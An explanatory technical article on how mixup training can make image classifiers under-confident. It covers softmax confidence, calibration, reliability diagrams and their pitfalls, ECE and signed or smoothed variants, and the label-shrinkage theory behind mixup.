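# Why mixup can make image classifiers under-confident, and how reliability diagrams show it

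## Predicted probabilities and training on mixed images

Mixup is a method for training image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Standard training pairs each picture with the name of its class. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion, so the network might learn from a picture labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *mixup* to raise accuracy and reduce memorization of the training data. After standard training, the probabilities a classifier assigns to its answers tend to be too high. Mixup lowers them, and strong mixing can lower them too far. For example, a network may be right 90% of the time on answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7.

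### Logits, softmax and confidence

For each picture, the last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.67.

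Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) therefore writes confidence as 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ)), where each margin Δⱼ is the amount by which the winning logit exceeds one of the others. Finite margins always give a confidence below 1. With two classes, margins of 2, 5 and 10 give confidences of 0.88, 0.993 and 0.99995.

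### Calibration

A probability is useful if it matches a rate of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A classifier should be right on 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8. It is over-confident at that level if only 65 are right, and under-confident if 92 are. The same network can be over-confident in one range of confidence and under-confident in another.

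Calibration is separate from accuracy. In a collection with ten equally common classes, a classifier that labels every image "cat" with confidence 0.1 is useless but perfectly calibrated, because it is right 10% of the time.

A finite set of images isn't enough to compute the probability in the definition exactly, so researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for these groups, and the expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between the two.

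Most of the measurements come from five public image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, cat and dog among them. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, assigns 50,000 to training and 10,000 to testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size, but in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training pictures per class.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has pictures of single digits from house numbers, with 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*.
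- Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels and about 100,000 training pictures, as galilai-group's *Tiny ImageNet* describes it.
- ImageNet, in the version that nearly everyone uses, has about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Why standard training pushes confidence up

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, and for classification the usual loss is cross-entropy:

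L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

where q is the label, written as a probability for each class. In standard training the label is one-hot, with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The sum then shrinks to a single term, −log p for the true class. At p = 0.7 this loss is 0.36, at 0.9 it is 0.11 and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The prediction is right in all three cases, so accuracy has nothing left to gain on that picture, and yet the loss can keep falling.

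*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit as pₖ − qₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and qₖ is the probability the label assigns to it. For the true class in an unmixed image, this is p − 1, which is negative until p reaches 1, so each training step raises the true class's logit and lowers the rest. The gradient shrinks as p grows but never reaches zero, because finite logits cannot make p equal 1.

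Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities minimize its average over the whole population of pictures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee good probabilities after training. The usual explanation is that the training set is finite and a large network can fit nearly all of it. The network is almost always right on those pictures, so confidence near 1 is accurate there. On new pictures it errs more often, but its confidence stays high.

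Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet (a common type of deep image network) trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the cross-entropy on test images got worse even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were becoming less accurate although it chose the right class more often. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) saw a similar pattern when training another network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-100. It was under-confident at first, but its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off.

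Growing margins make calibration worse when confidence already exceeds accuracy and accuracy fails to keep up, but they do not do so by themselves, as *No Free Efficiency* points out. Memorization is also not the only cause of over-confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work by Bai and colleagues showing that logistic regression, a far simpler classifier, is over-confident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

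### The over-confidence finding

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this no longer held for the networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%, while the much more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%. Most of the other networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The exceptions were on datasets where the networks made very few errors, such as SVHN, where the ECE was 0.4%.

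Guo and colleagues then varied each factor separately. ECE rose with depth, width, and the use of batch normalization, a technique that rescales a network's internal signals during training. It fell with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown causation, but the pattern fits the account above, in which networks with more capacity and less regularization reach a lower training loss by raising confidence.

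The finding has held up for plain cross-entropy training. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) still shows a network trained this way with most of its confidences near 1. But in *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were under-confident on ImageNet. These models differ from older ones in architecture, pretraining and regularization all at once, so over-confidence seems to come from particular training recipes rather than from deep networks in general.

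### Mixup

Mixup alters the recipe at the level of the data. It takes two training pictures x₁ and x₂ with one-hot labels y₁ and y₂, draws a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂
y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Suppose the first picture is a cat, the second is a dog and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture has brightness 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 in the blend. The result looks like a cat with a faint dog showing through. Its label is 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and, in CIFAR-10, 0 for each of the other eight classes.

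This is a soft label, and its cross-entropy loss reaches a minimum of 0.61 when the network outputs exactly 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, which requires a margin of only 0.85 between the two logits. A much more confident output of 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog raises the loss to 1.39.

The mixing weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)(1 − λ)^(α−1) and symmetric about one half. When α, the mixing strength, is below 1, the weights concentrate near 0 and 1, so most blends are close to one of the original images. When α is 1, all weights are equally likely. When α is above 1, the weights concentrate around one half, and near-equal blends become common. As α approaches 0, mixup approaches standard training.

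| Mixing strength α | Draws of λ below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Average share of the dominant picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 48% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.69 |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 0.60 |

Zhang and colleagues used mixing strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 for ImageNet, where they found that large values kept the network from fitting the data well. For the CIFAR datasets they used 1, which reduced a small ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%. When they deliberately corrupted the training labels, they used values as high as 32. The right strength depends on the task, and they chose it for accuracy, not calibration.

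### Three related methods

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) moves the blending inside the network. For each batch, the method picks a layer at random, runs both images through the network up to that layer, and blends the two sets of activations and the two labels with the same λ. If the input is the only eligible layer, the method is ordinary mixup.

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) replaces a rectangle of one picture with the matching patch of another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. A picture that is 60% dog and 40% cat by area gets the label 0.6 dog, 0.4 cat. Unlike in mixup, the pictures are not blended, so each pixel comes from only one photograph.

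Label smoothing changes the labels but not the images. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* replaces each one-hot label y with (1 − ε)y + ε/K, where K is the number of classes and ε is a small constant. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, while the mixing methods soften labels by an amount that varies with λ. If both images show the same class, as in one random pair in ten on CIFAR-10, mixing leaves the label one-hot.

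### Temperature scaling

It is also possible to leave training as it is and correct the probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number T before the softmax:

confidence = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the margins between logits and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, confidence is 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change. Guo and colleagues chose the T that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out pictures, which cut the ECE of their CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%.

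The fitted temperature also roughly indicates whether a network is over-confident or under-confident overall. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) used temperatures of 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet for networks trained on one-hot labels. Temperatures above 1 correct over-confidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) trained two networks to classify brain scans, using label smoothing with ε = 0.1. The networks were right about 96% of the time but under-confident, and their fitted temperatures averaged 0.62. Sharma trained no comparison networks without smoothing, so the result doesn't establish that the soft labels caused the under-confidence.

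Soft labels have still often reduced over-confidence. In the experiments of Müller and colleagues, label smoothing alone reduced the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 2.4%, nearly as much as temperature scaling did. *h-calibration* (2025) lists both mixup and label smoothing among the training-time remedies for over-confidence, but also cites negative reports on such methods. For mixup, Thulasidasan and colleagues found the lowest ECE with α between 0.2 and 0.4. At higher values, the ECE rose again because the networks had become under-confident.

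The mixup formulas give reason to suspect that the method can overcorrect over-confidence. The softness of a mixup label depends on λ, which is drawn at random from a distribution the experimenter chose and is unrelated to how often the network is wrong. The images a classifier meets in use are also not blends. In principle, a network could assign "cat" a probability of 0.7 for a blend that is 70% cat and 0.99 for a clear photograph of a cat, and be well calibrated on real photographs. Networks trained with strong mixing often fail to do this.

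## How a reliability diagram is built, read and misread

Reliability diagrams come from weather forecasting. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace them to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920. The tables grouped forecasts by stated probability and showed how often the event occurred in each group. Later writers presented the tables as plots, which machine-learning researchers adopted in the 2000s.

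DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider weather forecasters who choose from a short list of probabilities. Each probability comes up many times, so the frequency of rain for each is easy to measure. A classifier's confidence can take any value, so a value such as 0.8312 may occur only once in a test set. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that if no value repeats, each observed frequency comes from a single example and must be 0 or 1, however good the predictions are. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence.

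### Building the diagram

The construction takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network on labeled test images that played no part in training. For each image, record the confidence and whether the prediction was right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, also called bins, and assign each image to the interval that contains its confidence.
3. For each group Bₘ, compute the mean confidence, conf(Bₘ), and the share of correct predictions, acc(Bₘ).
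4. Plot one point per group, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal.

Points above the diagonal mean under-confidence, and points below it mean over-confidence.

The ECE averages the points' vertical distances from the diagonal, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of images in group m and n is the number of images in the test set.

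Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test images and its confidences all fall between 0.5 and 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Confidence interval | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 123 | 0.82 | +0.17 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 279 | 0.93 | +0.18 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 350 | 0.85 | 343 | 0.98 | +0.13 |
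| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 100 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

All five points lie above the diagonal. The ECE is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.17 + 0.30 × 0.18 + 0.35 × 0.13 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.145. Over the whole test set, mean confidence is 0.77 and accuracy is 0.915.

### The direction of the error

Suppose another network has the same confidences and counts but gets only 40, 72, 171, 252 and 90 images right. Its accuracies are 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.72 and 0.90, so each point lies as far below the diagonal as the corresponding point lay above it. The ECE is again 0.145, although this network is over-confident and its overall accuracy is only 0.625. The two networks need opposite corrections. A temperature above 1 would improve the over-confident network's calibration and worsen the under-confident one's. The ECE alone can't show which correction is needed, because taking the absolute value removes the sign of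 each gap.

Dropping the absolute value restores the direction. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits this "expected signed calibration error" to Verhaeghe and colleagues, who proposed it for models that detect an irregular heartbeat. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) also uses signed metrics, with positive values for under-confidence. With that sign convention, the sum simplifies:

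Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)) = overall accuracy − mean confidence

This gives 0.915 − 0.77 = +0.145 for the under-confident network and 0.625 − 0.77 = −0.145 for the over-confident one. The formula no longer includes the groups, so the choice of intervals doesn't affect the result.

The signed error can hide miscalibration because opposite gaps cancel. If a network is under-confident by 0.1 on half its predictions and over-confident by 0.1 on the other half, its signed error is 0 and its ECE is 0.1. Both papers therefore recommend reporting the signed error alongside the ECE. In the experiments in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, the two usually had nearly the same magnitude, because most models erred in one direction on nearly all their predictions.

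The ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence, and it equals that gap when confidence is too low in every group or too high in every group. Readers can use this as a rough check when a paper prints no diagram. If accuracy exceeds mean confidence by about as much as the ECE, the network is under-confident almost everywhere.

### Variants in the mixup literature

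Several papers on mixup plot accuracy minus confidence on the vertical axis, instead of accuracy alone. The diagonal becomes a horizontal line at zero, with under-confidence above it and over-confidence below. The under-confident network in the example would have points at heights of 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.05. This format makes small gaps easier to see and lets several networks fit on one plot. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) uses it with confidence divided into 15 equal intervals. In that paper's CIFAR-100 plot, only the networks trained with mixup rise above zero.

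Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, draw the same kind of plot and call it a reliability curve. They also replace confidence on the horizontal axis with the distance between a test image and the nearest training image, measured in a representation that a separate network learned without labels. That version shows whether the error grows on unfamiliar images. Subtracting accuracy from confidence would reverse the signs, so the axis label on any such plot is worth checking.

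Thulasidasan and colleagues plotted the joint density of accuracy and confidence at several epochs (passes through the training set) to track how their VGG-16 network became over-confident. Under standard training, the density crosses the diagonal, so reliability diagrams drawn at different epochs might look very different. With mixup, the density stays closer to the diagonal at the same epochs.

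The same paper introduces the overconfidence error:

OE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · conf(Bₘ) · max(conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ), 0)

A group contributes only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and contributes more when its confidence is high. Thulasidasan and colleagues designed the measure for high-risk uses, in which confident mistakes do the most damage. It is 0.109 for the over-confident network in the example and exactly 0 for the under-confident one. A network that got every image right with confidence 0.2 would also get 0, the best possible score.

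When Thulasidasan and colleagues raised the mixing strength, the overconfidence error kept falling even after the ECE had begun to rise. Someone who looked only at the overconfidence error would wrongly conclude that the strongest mixing gave the best-calibrated probabilities.

### Sparse groups and sampling noise

Each point on a reliability diagram is an estimate from a limited number of images. If a group of n images has a true accuracy of a, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). If the network were calibrated, the measured accuracy of 300 images at a confidence of 0.75 would have a standard error of 0.025. The gap of 0.18 in the example is about seven times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

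The group at 0.95 is less clear-cut. A calibrated network would have a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of getting all 100 of those images right. If the group had only 10 images, the probability would be about 60%. The point would be in the same place on the diagram, but it would be almost no evidence of under-confidence. Accurate networks often produce such sparse groups in the lower intervals, because most of their confidences are close to 1.

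Bröcker and Smith (2006) deal with this in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* by adding consistency bars. They assume that the stated probabilities are right, simulate outcomes from them many times, and recompute each group's accuracy each time. The bar covers the range where most of the simulated accuracies fall. For the 100 images at a confidence of 0.55, a 95% bar would run from about 45 to 65 correct answers, and the under-confident network got 70. For the 100 images at 0.95, it would run from about 90 to 99.

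Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, distinguish these bars from confidence bands. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and gives the range of results expected from a calibrated classifier, whereas a confidence band lies around the measured curve and gives a range of plausible values for the true curve. Both depend on the test cases being independent or at least exchangeable, a condition that near-duplicate photographs could violate.

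Another remedy is to show the number of predictions in each group, usually as a histogram under the diagram. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, overlays one histogram for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. It also marks mean confidence and mean accuracy with a cross, which would be at (0.77, 0.915) for the under-confident network in the example. A cross above the diagonal means that the model is under-confident on average.

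The histogram also shows how widely the predicted probabilities are spread. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is a single point on the diagonal, and so is a classifier that labels every image "cat" with confidence 0.1 when a tenth of the images are cats. DeGroot and Fienberg called one calibrated forecaster more refined than another, roughly, when its probabilities spread further toward 0 and 1. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes a similar case for classifiers. It found two recalibration methods much harder to compare on plots that showed calibration without this spread, which it calls sharpness.

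Sampling noise also inflates the ECE, because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so random gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. With the five group sizes in the example, a perfectly calibrated network would have an average ECE of about 0.02, or about 0.07 if each group were split into ten. An ECE of 0.145 is far above both values, but an ECE of 0.02 on 1,000 images is indistinguishable from perfect calibration. With 10,000 test images and the original five groups, noise would contribute only about 0.007.

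*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes a correction that estimates the bias within each group and subtracts it. The estimate comes from the jackknife, which repeats a calculation with one observation left out each time.

### Choosing the groups

The intervals can have equal width, as in the example, or hold equal numbers of images. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes both, using a bar instead of a point for each group. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 15 groups of equal width were the most popular choice in 2020, although groups with equal numbers of images gave a less biased estimate of the ECE.

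Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 92 forecasts of rain at Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 intervals of equal width. The three diagrams looked drastically different. Diagrams using groups with equal numbers of forecasts were also unstable, usually because several forecasts had the same value at a boundary between groups. The sample is tiny by the standards of image classification, but they report that such instability can also occur in large datasets.

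Choosing the number of groups involves a trade-off, which *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) works out for forecasts of continuous quantities. Wide intervals can hide errors because positive and negative gaps within an interval cancel when averaged. Given unlimited data, grouping can therefore only lower the measured calibration error. With a finite sample, narrow intervals leave too few cases in each group, and noise hides the error.

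Kipnis gives an example with 5,000 forecasts and a true calibration error of 0.127, where the error switches between positive and negative through 50 full cycles. With 50 equal intervals, each interval contains one full cycle, so the error cancels completely. The largest number of intervals that keeps the combined risk of a false alarm and a missed error at 10% is 303.

The choice of confidence intervals affects ECE much less when a network's error has the same sign at every confidence. For example, merging all five groups of the under-confident network into one leaves its ECE at 0.145. The choice therefore matters most for networks that are nearly calibrated, or that are over-confident at some confidences and under-confident at others. Changing the intervals is unlikely to create or hide a large, consistent shortfall in confidence.

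Some diagrams plot each group at the midpoint of its interval instead of at its mean confidence, which can make a network look under-confident when it isn't. Suppose a calibrated network has a mean confidence of 0.99 in the top interval, from 0.9 to 1.0, and is right 99% of the time there. If the group is plotted at the midpoint, 0.95, it appears under-confident by 0.04.

### Diagrams and estimates without fixed intervals

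Hard boundaries between groups can also make the ECE change sharply when confidences barely change. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.700 on every image and is right on 70% of them, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence drops to 0.699 on the images it gets right and rises to 0.701 on the others, a boundary at 0.7 puts the two sets in separate groups, with accuracies of 100% and 0%. The ECE jumps from 0 to 0.42, even though no confidence moved by more than 0.001.

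Błasiok and Nkkiran remove the boundaries between intervals by smoothing. At each confidence level, their curve is an average of outcomes, weighted by a bell-shaped function that gives closer predictions more weight. A prediction at 0.70 counts almost fully toward the estimate at 0.701 and very little toward the estimate at 0.9. The width of the bell sets the amount of smoothing, and their procedure chooses the width that equals the resulting calibration error, so the user has nothing to tune. The curve is thicker where there are more predictions, and the shading around it shows the uncertainty. On one dataset, the ordinary ECE with 15 intervals was 0.161, and their smooth ECE was 0.138 ± 0.016.

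Smooth ECE and binned ECE measure slightly different things, so it isn't safe to compare a smooth ECE in one paper with a binned ECE in another. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* also lists a different metric called smooth ECE, with a fixed width of 0.01. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses the software of Błasiok and Nakkiran for its diagrams but sets the width to 0.05 by hand, a choice the automatic rule was meant to remove.

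CORP, a method from Dimitriadis and colleagues, uses the data to determine the groups. It sorts the predictions by probability and starts with each distinct value as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, CORP merges the two, until the frequencies never fall as the probability rises. The result is a staircase in which each flat step is a group. The method has no settings, so two people with the same data will draw the same diagram. It assumes that a higher stated probability never goes with a lower true frequency. That is usually reasonable for confidence, but the merging would hide any real exception.

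*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the calculation of the ECE itself. It uses part of the test data to fit a recalibration map, a function that takes the network's probabilities and returns corrected ones. On the remaining data, the method uses only the direction of each correction. For the event "the prediction is right", the outcome is 1 when true and 0 when false. If the map raises a confidence, the method records the outcome minus the confidence, and if the map lowers it, the method records the confidence minus the outcome. The estimate is the average of these numbers.

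A correction in the wrong direction reduces that average, so the estimate cannot exceed the true error on average, whereas the binned ECE tends to be too high. The method can also split the total into over-confidence and under-confidence. On test problems with a known calibration error, it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-outcome predictions.

### Errors that cancel inside a group

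*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) warns that a group's measured error may be far too small when the group contains both over-confident and under-confident predictions. Suppose a network classifies 100 ships and 100 cats, all with a confidence of 0.75, and gets 95 ships and 55 cats right. Its accuracy over the 200 images is 0.75, so the group's point lies exactly on the diagonal, even though the network is under-confident by 0.20 on ships and over-confident by 0.20 on cats.

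Narrower intervals, smoothing and the staircase method cannot reveal this, since all 200 images have the same confidence. The usual definition of calibration considers only accuracy and confidence, so by that definition the network has no calibration error. Someone who uses the network only to identify ships would still get probabilities that are much too low.

The remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each kind of image. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) warns of this "pooling trap" and plots one diagram for all its data beside one for each subset. It also averages the ECE over subsets with equal weight, so that large subsets don't dominate the result. Wen and colleagues compute the difference between accuracy and confidence for each class in CIFAR-10, where cars and ships are easy to classify and cats and dogs are hard.

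Splitting the data makes the groups smaller, though. The CIFAR-100 test set has only 100 images per class, so a 15-group diagram of one class averages fewer than seven images per group. That is enough data to support roughly a single accuracy-minus-confidence gap for each class.

### Looking only at the top class

A classifier assigns a probability to every class, but the usual diagram uses only the largest. Suppose two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.7. One gives the remaining 0.3 to "dog", and the other spreads it over eight kinds of vehicle. Their confidence is the same, and if they are right equally often, their diagrams are the same too. But the second network's probabilities are probably much worse for a user who needs to know what the animal is if it isn't a cat.

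Checking the full set of probabilities by grouping is impractical. With ten classes and every probability rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 possible combinations, while the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. Berta and colleagues say researchers check only the top class because the number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of classes. Their method extends to all classes without groups, and it was the most accurate of five such estimators in their tests. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that researchers still don't agree on how to define calibration error for more than two classes.

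A simpler option is to draw a diagram for each class, with the predicted probability of, say, "cat" on the horizontal axis and the actual frequency of cats on the vertical axis. An under-confident network keeps its probabilities too close to the middle, so its points can fall on either side of the diagonal. Images with a cat probability of 0.8 might be cats 95% of the time, which puts that point above the diagonal, while images with a cat probability of 0.1 might be cats only 2% of the time, which puts that point below it. The rule that points above the diagonal mean under-confidence therefore holds only if the horizontal axis shows the probability of the predicted class.

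## What theory says mixing does to confidence

The loss that mixup minimizes partly explains why a network trained with it can be under-confident, which a reliability diagram can show but not explain. This loss is computed over pairs of pictures, which makes it hard to compare with standard training. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) rewrites it as a loss over single pictures. In this version, each picture moves part of the way toward the average training picture, its label moves the same fraction of the way toward the average label, and zero-mean random noise is added to both.

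### From pairs of pictures to shrunk labels

The mixup loss averages over all ordered pairs of training pictures and over the mixing weight λ. A blend of 30% picture A and 70% picture B is the same training example as a blend of 70% B and 30% A, and the symmetric Beta(α, α) distribution makes the two orderings equally likely. The average therefore stays the same if the picture with the larger share always comes first. Call that share θ. It lies between 1/2 and 1, and each training picture xᵢ enters the loss through the blends in which it dominates:

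θxᵢ + (1 − θ)xⱼ, with the label θyᵢ + (1 − θ)yⱼ

The partner xⱼ is equally likely to be any of the n training pictures, including xᵢ itself. Averaging over partners and shares replaces xⱼ with the average picture x̄, yⱼ with the average label ȳ, and θ with its mean θ̄. The averages are

x̃ᵢ = x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄)
ỹᵢ = ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ)

A particular blend differs from x̃ᵢ by some amount δᵢ, and its label differs from ỹᵢ by some amount εᵢ. Both differences have a mean of zero, because x̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ are the averages. The mixup loss is then

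L = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(ỹᵢ + εᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ + δᵢ))]

where f is the network, ℓ is the loss on one example, and E averages over θ and the partner. The identity is exact, and it holds for any network.

The amount of shrinkage depends only on α. The larger of λ and 1 − λ exceeds one half by |λ − 1/2|, so θ̄ is one half plus the average of that distance. The integral has a closed form because the derivative of [λ(1 − λ)]^α is α(1 − 2λ)[λ(1 − λ)]^(α−1), which is the Beta density multiplied by 1 − 2λ and a constant. The result is

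θ̄ = 1/2 + 2^(−2α) / (αB(α, α))

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. As α approaches 0, θ̄ approaches 1 and nothing shrinks. As α grows, θ̄ approaches 1/2.

On CIFAR-10 all ten classes are equally common, so ȳ assigns 0.1 to each. At α = 1, θ̄ is 0.75, and the true class's entry in the shrunk label is 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775. On average, the dominant picture contributes 0.75 of this and its partner contributes 0.025, because one partner in ten shows the same class. Each of the other nine classes gets 0.025.

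The shrunk label also equals θ̄yᵢ + (1 − θ̄)ȳ. When all classes are equally common, this is exactly label smoothing with ε = 1 − θ̄. At α = 0.2, ε is 0.10, a common choice for label smoothing without mixup.

| Mixing strength α | θ̄ | Equivalent label smoothing ε | True class's entry, ten classes | Draws with a larger share above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 42% |
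| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.775 | 2% |

### What softer labels do to a linear model

Carratino and colleagues proved that shrunk labels make predictions less certain in one simple case. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is 0 if one class has all the probability and log K if K classes share it equally. Their Proposition 1 covers models whose logits are a linear function of the input. Let H₀ be the average entropy of such a model's predictions after it has minimized cross-entropy on the original labels. If the same kind of model minimizes cross-entropy on the shrunk labels instead, its average entropy is at least

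θ̄H₀ + (1 − θ̄)H(ȳ)

where H(ȳ) is the entropy of the average label.

The bound follows from two facts. First, a linear model's average loss at its minimum equals the average entropy of its predictions, because the gradient is zero there, so replacing the labels with the predictions doesn't change the average loss. Second, cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the lowest loss on a mixture of two sets of labels is at least the same mixture of the lowest losses on each set. The shrunk labels are a mixture of the original labels, where the lowest loss is H₀, and a set in which every label is ȳ, where no model's loss can be below H(ȳ).

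With ten equally common classes, H(ȳ) is log 10, or 2.30. At α = 1 the average entropy must therefore be at least 0.25 × 2.30 = 0.58, even if the original labels led to completely certain predictions. The confidence of a prediction with an entropy of 0.58 depends on how the remaining probability is spread. It is about 0.89 if the other nine classes share the remainder equally, and about 0.74 if a single class gets all of it.

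The proposition has other limits besides linearity. It models shrunken labels but unchanged images and no added noise, so it describes label smoothing more closely than mixup. It also covers only predictions on the training images. Because it doesn't involve accuracy, it can't show whether the less certain predictions fall below, on, or above the diagonal of a reliability diagram.

### Why the shrunk label is not a forecast

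Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with mixup can be more confident than the shrunk labels suggest. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet at α = 1, where the shrunk label is 0.775. It was under-confident, with an accuracy of 96% and an ECE of 0.10. Since the gap between accuracy and mean confidence can't exceed the ECE, mean confidence was at least about 0.86, and close to that if the network was under-confident in every confidence bin. At α = 0.4 the same design had an accuracy of 96% and an ECE of 0.019, so its mean confidence was at least 0.94, compared with a shrunk label of 0.86.

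Mean confidence can also fall below the shrunk label's entry for the true class. On CIFAR-100 at α = 1, that entry is about 0.75. Thulasidasan and colleagues' network classified 79.5% of the test pictures correctly with an ECE of 0.091, and they attribute that error to under-confidence as well. If all of the error was under-confidence, mean confidence was about 0.70. The shrunk label doesn't account for test pictures that are hard to classify for reasons unrelated to mixing.

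More recent figures for CIFAR-10 are similar. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 95.6% and an ECE of 14.0% for an 18-layer network trained with mixup, compared with 94.7% and 3.3% for standard training. The paper doesn't give the direction of the calibration error, but at least 9.6 of the 14.0 points must be under-confidence. Confidence can't exceed 1, so over-confidence can contribute no more to the ECE than the error rate, which is 4.4 percentage points here.

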